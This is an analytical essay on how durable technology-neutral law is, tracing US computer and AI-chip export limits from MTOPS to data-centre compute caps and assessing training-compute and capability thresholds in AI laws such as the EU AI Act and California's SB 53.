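Bennett Moses argues that technology-neutral drafting can treat existing technologies evenly but cannot guarantee good results for future ones. A rule that limits stopping distances, for example, is fair to every kind of brake now on sale. But its purpose is to prevent injuries, and it would ban a future car that had weak brakes but bounced harmlessly off anything it hit.

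A drafter can try to solve this problem by stating a more general goal, such as avoiding harmful collisions. That would cover the bouncing car, but perhaps not a vehicle that flies or passes through walls. The only wording certain to suit every invention would be something like "All must act so as to preserve human life", which gives a car manufacturer almost no guidance. Bennett Moses therefore advises drafters to choose the most general goal that people can still apply in practice. In some fields that goal can be quite general. Rules against excessive market power, for example, should suit most new products.

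Sometimes lawmakers cannot write a usable technology-neutral rule. When Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, the only known way to prevent stations from interfering with each other was to give them separate frequencies. Engineers later found ways to share a frequency, but a 1927 law that required stations only to "avoid interference" would have left broadcasters without usable instructions.

Other legal scholars have criticised the idea of neutrality. Bert-Jaap Koops pointed out in 2006 that people use the term for several different aims, including equal treatment of competing products and wording that lasts. These aims can conflict with each other and with legal certainty. Chris Reed made a similar distinction in 2007 between laws that apply the same way to every technology and laws that avoid favouring one version of a technology over another. Equal treatment can require technology-specific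 wording. Bennett Moses notes that unwanted faxes cost their recipients more than unwanted emails, which may justify stricter rules for faxes.

In 2010, Paul Ohm defended technology-specific surveillance laws. He argued that when police adopt a new tool that such a law does not cover, the legislature has to debate whether they should have it, whereas a neutral law extends the old powers to it automatically. Drawing mainly on copyright law, Brad Greenberg argued in 2016 that neutral statutes can also lead courts to apply old policy choices to technologies that legislators never considered.

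Ohm's argument depends on legislators revisiting outdated laws. The British Parliament did so within weeks when it feared that babies would be cloned. Congress never removed the 180-day threshold for email, even after the House voted unanimously to do so, and the EU took eight years to replace its rules for edited plants. A specific law may well prompt a new debate, but the debate may not end in a decision, especially when somebody benefits from the old rule.

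### Who decides what the words cover?

Marco Almada's *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation* offers a way to connect these criticisms by treating neutrality as a form of delegation. Whatever its aim, neutral wording leaves someone else to decide whether and how technical details matter. Using the EU AI Act as an example, Almada asks who receives that power, what safeguards apply and whether the delegation serves the regulators' aims. Specific wording usually leaves fewer decisions to others, though it still leaves some, as the argument over "mutagenesis" showed.

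Bennett Moses similarly concluded that the legislature should set a broad goal and leave the details to an expert agency and to judges who interpret the law according to its purpose. Bennett Moses relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so American agencies have lost some of the authority this approach depended on.

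The biotechnology cases suggest that neutral wording works when it names the harm or purpose lawmakers care about and somebody has the authority to apply it. The Biological Weapons Convention is excellently worded but has nobody to enforce it, so its scope has lasted much better than its control over weapons. The British definition was badly worded for cloning, but a regulator and judges who interpreted it according to its purpose kept it working until Parliament replaced it.

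That authority has to go beyond interpreting the rules. The EU's Court of Justice could decide whether gene-edited plants were GMOs, but it could not design a lighter assessment for them, so breeders had to wait for a new law.

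## What happened to earlier numerical limits on computers and chips?

The EU's 2026 law on edited plants counts changes to DNA. The number of such changes that occur in nature stays much the same from year to year, whereas computer performance has grown exponentially. Since at least 1992, the United States has used performance limits to decide which computers companies may export without a licence. These export controls are probably the longest record of how fixed limits on computing age, and they are relevant to newer limits such as the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP.

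A numerical limit can fail because ordinary products outgrow it, because designers make a product that stays under it but is still good enough to worry the government, or because the measured quantity no longer tracks the danger. Raising the limit addresses only the first problem.

### From 195 to 190,000

In the 1990s the government rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated the figure from a machine's specifications. Officials worried about fast computers because weapons designers use them, for example to simulate nuclear explosions.

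McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace how the limits rose. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into tiers, and the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in about fifty countries of concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The last column compares that limit with the speeds of machines using one to eight mass-market processors. Most of these speeds come from two reports by GAO, the auditing office of Congress, *Export Controls* (1999) and its follow-up, *Export Controls* (2000).

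| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Time until officials replaced it | Time until ordinary machines passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | About 2 years | Under 8 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | About 2 years | Under 6 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3½ years | Under 4 years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6 months | About 18 months (forecast) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months | About a year (forecast) |
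| August 2000 | 28,000 | 5 months | Not before its replacement |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 1 year | Apparently not before its replacement |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years | Not by mid-2002 |

The first two times are upper bounds, based on a single Pentium III chip that ran at 1,710 MTOPS in October 1999. An eight-processor Pentium machine had reached 8,983 MTOPS by then. The forecasts refer to a 26,000 MTOPS machine that manufacturers expected to sell widely in early 2001. The times are longer if "ordinary" means a new desktop computer, since those reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS only around 2004.

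Some limits became outdated quickly because officials left little room for faster computers. In July 1999, they set the limit for civilian buyers at 12,300 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), when Intel expected an eight-processor machine to reach 12,251 MTOPS within a year.

The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Faster chips explain only part of the rise. In 1999 and 2000 officials based the limit on machines with up to eight processors, but in 2002 they based it on a server with 32. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the industry had told officials that such servers would be widely available early that year. GAO called the 2002 increase premature. It contacted the ten companies that the President's report had named as makers of the server, and only Unisys was producing it.

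Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 190,000 limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. By then the government was using the limit to restrict the computers it thought it could control, a more modest aim than denying other countries militarily useful ones.

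### Congress adds a waiting period

In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of concern. Four departments had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The President could raise the threshold, but the change took effect only six months after a report to Congress justifying it.

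The market could change a lot in six months. By October 1999 single chips from AMD and Motorola had passed 2,000 MTOPS, so the duty covered some ordinary personal computers. President Clinton had proposed raising the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS that July. On 1 February 2000 the administration announced both that this figure was in force and that 12,500 would replace it. The replacement took effect on 14 August, and sixteen days later the administration told Congress about the next increase, to 28,000.

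The notice requirement also covered many sales that raised too little concern to require a licence. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers for export to these countries, and GAO found that only 141 of them, or 3.4 percent, had needed a licence.

Congress wanted the delay so that it could examine the security risks, but the President's reports gave it little information about them. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, while a government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. The law required the reports to assess how the computers newly released from controls would affect national security, but none of the reports GAO audited did so properly.

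In October 2000 Congress cut the wait before a new limit could take effect to 60 days. The President announced the 190,000 limit on 2 January 2002, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) applied it 60 days later, from 3 March. The shorter wait helped the limit keep up with faster machines, but by then the way of measuring performance had problems of its own.

### Cheap computers, joined together

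The limits applied only to individual machines, so a buyer could avoid them by linking many small computers into a cluster. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. When the government set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS fifteen months later, it restricted single machines with less than half the power of a cluster that needed no licence. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective and that raising the limit to 70,000 would not have changed that.

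A Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that clusters did not match a purpose-built machine. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, also told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule the work by hand. The controls may still have slowed some weapons programmes, though far less than one would expect from the numerical limits.

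MTOPS was also a poor way to rank single machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast data moved through the rest of the computer. A Stanford study had criticised the measure in 1995, but the Commerce Department said in 2002 that replacing it would require changing the law. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements.

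A new formula replaced MTOPS in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of forty states that coordinate export controls, agreed to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS did not distinguish enough between machines built from cheap processors and specialised supercomputers. MTOPS also counted calculations on short numbers, which even cheap processors could do quickly for multimedia. Including them could double a machine's apparent scientific power.

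The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The limit was 0.75. A vector supercomputer reached it at about 0.83 trillion calculations per second, and a machine made from ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. Officials chose this limit partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

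This fixed the ranking, but the new limit still needed raising as computers improved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records one increase, which again required a report to Congress.

The formula also does not count operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. This hardly mattered in 2006, but AI chips do most of their work on such numbers. A measure suited to simulating explosions was therefore a bad guide to a chip's value for AI.

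### A chip made to fit the rule

On 7 October 2022 the United States announced restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, and they took effect two weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, design weapons and monitor its citizens.

A chip fell into the new restricted category only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for data moving between the chip and other chips, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). This speed matters because developers train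 large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold the A100, which met both conditions. It could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing score, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, so it was outside the new category.

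A limit can still work when companies design chips to stay within it. The 2022 rule would have worked if slower links had made the A800 useless for training advanced models. But a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

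The bureau dropped link speed from the test. If it had only lowered the link limit to 400, Nvidia could have sold a chip with links at 399. From 17 November 2023, just under thirteen months after the 2022 test took effect, any data-centre chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of its link speed, and this applied to the A800.

The new rule also introduced performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have split a powerful chip into smaller ones and sold more of them. The A800 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. Half an A800 would score only 2,496 but have the same density. It would still fall into the strictest category, which included any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A less strict category covered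 less dense chips that scored at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or more.

To avoid restricting the processors in gaming computers, the bureau exempted chips scoring below 4,800 that companies had not "designed or marketed" for data centres. The 1992 American law on digital recorders used the same words, and they have the same weakness here, because a buyer can use a chip in ways its maker never advertised.

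Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, so it fell outside both categories. Its memory was faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's much more powerful restricted chip. Fast memory is especially useful for running a finished model, while the limits had focused on the processing needed to train one. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and in July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences.

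### Counting chips by the data centre

Officials have since tried to limit total computing power as well as individual chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a worldwide licensing system. It would have given many countries an allocation of total processing performance, and the bureau explained in guidance which shipments would count against it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

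The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) relaxed the policy on China. Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences for restricted chips, but they now consider applications case by case if a chip's processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. The processing limit is more than four times the 2022 one, and the rule adds a limit on memory bandwidth, the property that had made the H20 attractive.

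It also makes designing chips to fall just within the limit much harder. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American users. A new chip made only for China could not meet these conditions. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. But a list of products fixed in January 2026 will gradually go out of date, so the bureau will have to revise it to keep the policy effective.

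Companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in a foreign data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it puts much closer scrutiny on sales to third-party data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also formally repealed most of the unenforced 2025 system.

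Adding up the chips deals with the clustering problem GAO described in 2000. The total also includes linked data centres that share their work, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one large cluster over several buildings. But Morrison Foerster is already advising operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers. If enough of them do, the bureau will have to decide which links between data centres count.

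As chips improve, the rule will also apply to smaller and smaller groups of them unless the bureau raises the 12 million total. A data centre would need 2,500 chips with a score of 4,800 to reach that total, but only about 570 with a score of 21,000.

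## Do training-compute thresholds still draw the right line?

The American export rules limit how fast a chip or computer can work. AI laws written since 2023 are instead based on the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for models to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea chose 10^26. Training runs have grown much larger since lawmakers picked these numbers, and developers have learned to get more out of a model after training it.

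### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers wanted to identify the few models that might be dangerous, preferably before release, and leave thousands of others alone. Nobody can yet measure danger directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk" and favours it because it is an objective quantity that regulators can act on early. Developers have to reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before they train it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are detectable because they need physical infrastructure and a great deal of power.

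Training compute is also a fair guide to capability. Researchers have found that a model's performance improves predictably as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. They call these relationships scaling laws, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes them as the bedrock of compute thresholds.

The estimate of six operations per parameter for each fragment of text gives a simple formula for a language model's training compute:

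C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of fragments, which developers call tokens. About two of the six operations go into making a prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

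Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. Llama's training compute is therefore almost four times the EU threshold and well under half the 10^26 threshold.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models is only some of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

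Outsiders often lack even these figures. When a developer keeps them private, Epoch AI can estimate a language model's compute from its test scores. On models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025 Epoch listed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but by May 2026 it was tracking the model as above 10^26, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. So compute is easy to measure mainly for the developer. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report it, with no independent technical means of checking.

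### Which thresholds are in force?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department settled on a better definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The main threshold mattered little before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month.

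The number outlived the order, because state legislators copied it.

| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 | Provider can contest; Commission can add smaller models | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
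| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | Further criteria for risk | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Starts on 1 January 2027, with the heaviest duties a year later |

The dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its turnover or €15 million.

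The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission treats as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The EU's basic duties apply to every general-purpose model. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and would narrowly qualify.

The American state laws also have two levels, but separate them by revenue. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the authorities about serious safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same 10^26 threshold in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released in Congress in June 2026, which would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less altogether.

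Jurisdictions differ even more in what they require above a threshold than in where they set it. The EU makes providers in its upper tier evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the other jurisdictions among the twenty they studied, including South Korea, legally requires model developers to do this. California asks large developers to explain how they assess risks but lets them choose the method. A badly placed threshold therefore does more harm in the EU, whether it is too high or too low.

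### A growing list of models

Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and none above 10^26. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might have been.

More recent counts are less useful. Using Epoch AI's data for May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. This is fewer than a year earlier, apparently because the count includes only notable models then on the market. The count is also probably too low, since developers have become more secretive about training. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* associated the leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP.

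Forecasts can partly fill the gap. Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. If the number rose from 30 to 165 at a steady percentage rate, it would be about 60 now.

The forecast assumes that the compute used for all AI work will grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the historical rate of 6.3 and a more cautious estimate of 3.4. It divides the training portion among models in roughly the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest one. As the largest models grow, the rest of that group grows with them, and eventually all of them exceed a fixed threshold.

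The forecast has errors in both directions. Its underlying database leaves out many less prominent models, but it also includes models that developers may never offer in the EU and video generators that may not count as general-purpose.

A higher fixed threshold would have the same problem a little later. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its slower and faster scenarios for 2027 gave 10 and 80, so the pace is very uncertain, but the count rises quickly in every scenario.

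### Where would the EU's line be if it had kept up?

EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. According to Ansari, the compute used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. Three years contain six doublings, so a line that kept pace would now be 64 times higher:

10^25 × 2^6 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's slightly faster trend of 4.6-fold a year would put the equivalent threshold at 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The correction is smaller when based on actual models. The largest model known in December 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the new threshold. If the largest models now use 10^27 FLOP, the equivalent threshold would be one-fifth of that, or 2 × 10^26. By any of these measures, the EU's threshold is now at least twenty times lower than its equivalent, and even 10^26 is somewhat low.

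Whether that is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the EU's upper tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, and that crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model does. That standard rises as the best models improve, but the threshold is fixed. GPT-4, trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the most advanced models when the negotiators met. A new model trained with the same compute almost certainly isn't among the most advanced today, but it would still be presumed to be.

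If legislators worry about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the compute threshold would have to fall over time. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model now than it did in 2023. The growth of the largest models doesn't justify raising the threshold, because a model does not become safer when somebody else trains a bigger one.

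The two views are now part of a policy debate in Washington. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Congress to require independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, as Quartz (2026) reported. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November that rules with such a threshold would burden smaller developers whose models are well behind the best. Because Sacks judges the threshold against the current leading models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues from specific dangers, including biological attacks, they could choose different thresholds even if they agreed on every fact about compute.

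### Letting a model work for longer

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) raises a more basic problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He argues that with enough extra inference compute, a model below a training-compute threshold could match one far above it.

Ord starts from earlier research suggesting that ten times more inference often helps as much as somewhere between three and ten times more training. From this comes a rule of thumb, in which each "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten:

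effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and a user then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute, so four such increases are equivalent to 2.8. The model therefore performs like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

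Using ten thousand times the usual compute for an answer is prohibitive only if people do it for every answer. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, or 8 × 10^14 for an answer of a thousand tokens. Ten thousand times that is 8 × 10^18. Someone could produce more than four million such answers before using as much compute as Meta used to train the model. Ord therefore expects the first problems to come from people who use huge amounts of inference on a few important tasks.

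The argument has limits, most of which Ord acknowledges. Many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Pistillo and Villalobos also give a less favorable exchange rate for very large increases. They estimate that in mathematics and coding, five or six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute usually replace three or four of training compute.

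Ord was writing when developers were reportedly getting disappointing results from training models much larger than GPT-4, and he considered a future in which nearly all growth went into inference. That premise has also aged, because training runs have kept growing even as inference has become more important. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity generally.

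*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found that none imposes a duty based on inference compute. The comparison covers only the EU, the revoked American order and the United Kingdom's voluntary approach, but the finding seems to hold for the newer American laws as well, since they also define the models they cover by the operations used to train and modify them.

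Adding inference to the total would be awkward. A training threshold applies to the model itself, so its developer can determine once whether the model is over the line. The amount of inference depends on the customer and the task, so the same model could be regulated in one use and exempt in another. Ord suggests a second, lower training threshold, perhaps at 10^24, for models specially trained to benefit from long reasoning. This might work, but Ord concedes that it would make the law more complicated and the boundary less clear.

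### Shortcuts in training

Inference is one of four routes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe by which a developer could end up with a more capable model than its training compute suggests. The others save compute during training itself:

- **Fine-tuning** means training a finished model further on selected material. It costs little and usually sharpens existing abilities, but a developer could do so much of it that it amounts to a larger model.
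- **Model reuse** means using one model to help train another. In distillation, for example, a new model learns from an older one's answers.
- **Model expansion** means enlarging a trained model and continuing from there, without starting again.

Developers mostly do these things for ordinary commercial reasons. A rule can lose track of capability without anyone trying to evade it.

Better counting can close part of this gap. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, and that regulators account for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model. A recital to the AI Act already counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, and California's law includes compute a developer uses to modify an earlier model. Neither clearly specifies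 how much of an older model's training compute to count when a new model learns from it.

According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a special category for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model. Legislators later removed it. CSIS thinks they were right, since a rule about distillation would have missed other methods of making small, powerful models. The autodialer definition had the same problem because it named a number generator, but New York legislators fixed theirs before the law took effect.

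### The defence: a first filter

Most people who defend compute thresholds accept these criticisms. Pistillo and Villalobos see the number as a way to pre-select models for closer attention, and Ansari calls it a useful "pre-screen" that cannot regulate what happens after training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to prepare to replace the metric as well as the value.

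A training-compute threshold can be a crude first screen as long as somebody corrects its mistakes, and the AI Act provides for this. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

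*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, as posing systemic risk even though its developer trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The American order would have covered ESM3 without such a decision, because it set a separate threshold for biological models and ESM3 used ten times that amount of compute. A single threshold for every kind of model may not be the best choice.

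Wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. A developer whose harmless model is over the line has a strong incentive to tell the Commission, but one whose dangerous model is below it does not, so officials have to find that model themselves. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. If about 60 models are over the line, as the forecast implies, the unit already has more models than staff, which leaves little time to search for others.

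The defence is much weaker for the American laws. They don't let anyone contest the presumption or add a smaller model, so the 10^26 threshold is the final test of whether a model is covered. Legislators dropped a clause from a draft of California's SB 53 that would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk. Even with that clause, the legislature would have had to pass another law to include those developers.

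In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. SB 53 demands much less of developers, so failing to cover a dangerous model matters less, but his objection to SB 1047 applies to it too.

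### What would a higher number repair?

Raising the EU's threshold would fix one of these failures, the inclusion of models no longer near the frontier. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above that threshold, compared with 165 above the current one, so the change would roughly halve the number of models covered. But if frontier compute doubles every six months, its growth would offset the tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months.

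Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also change whom the rules cover. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral trained its Large 2 model with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the upper tier today. Schwab and colleagues found that, as of July 2026, no developer based in the EU had reached 10^26. The EU's strictest duties would therefore apply, for now, only to foreign companies' models. This would benefit Mistral, but American officials would probably object.

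A threshold that moved automatically would avoid repeated amendments. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, and their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A small office could plan for that. But developers would no longer know in advance whether the law applied to them, because a competitor's larger model could move the threshold. A company's model could also drop out of the upper tier when a competitor trained a larger one, even though it was as risky as before.

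None of this helps with models that the threshold misses, and raising the threshold would make that problem worse. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs only about 27 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^26. The 10^25 model is now at the edge of the EU's upper tier. A threshold of 10^26 would leave it well outside, along with every distilled or expanded model of similar size. Better rules for counting training compute would bring some of these models back into the tier, but they still wouldn't count inference.

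The EU therefore has a reasonable case for raising its compute threshold, provided that it uses the staff time it saves to find dangerous models below the new threshold. Otherwise, it would wrongly include fewer safe models, an error that developers can correct, but miss more dangerous ones, which developers have no reason to report.

An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common tests as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The amount of compute needed to qualify would have fallen as training became more efficient, without an amendment. But developers would have had to predict how well a model would perform to know whether the law applied, rather than just add up its training operations. The final bill went back to a fixed number of operations.

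## Are capability triggers more durable?

A capability trigger, such as the one in the early draft of SB 1047, refers directly to what a model can do, so it should last longer than a trigger based on the number of training operations. But its durability depends on how the drafter describes the capability.

A fixed trigger is a specific task or score, such as 80 percent on a particular test. The SB 1047 draft used a fixed trigger, since 2024 performance would have remained the standard. A relative trigger compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as they improve. A harm-based trigger is an outcome the model could make possible, such as an amateur building a biological weapon.

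### Two routes into the EU's upper tier

The AI Act's test of "high-impact capabilities", in Article 51(1)(a), is a relative trigger, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet it. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

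Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it makes such a decision. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the list as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost, time and energy of training, test results, and how many businesses and other users the model has. The annex also mentions the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Much of the list therefore concerns what went into a model or how widely people use it, and only part concerns what the model can do.

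Under Article 51(1)(a), a model could in principle enter the upper tier on capability alone, without any Commission decision. But a provider that trained its model with less than 10^25 FLOP would have to compare it with its competitors' best models and then volunteer for extra duties. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model purely for its capabilities.

### How long does a test score last?

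In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar, game-like environments. Humans could solve all of them, while the most advanced models scored under 1 percent. A legislature that wanted to regulate only remarkable future models might have set the trigger at a score of 80 percent.

Eight months later, it was unclear whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met that threshold. It scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result ARC Prize verified, but 70.3 percent with the standard setup. A law with a fixed score would have to specify the software around the model as well as the test, and developers keep improving that software after a model's release.

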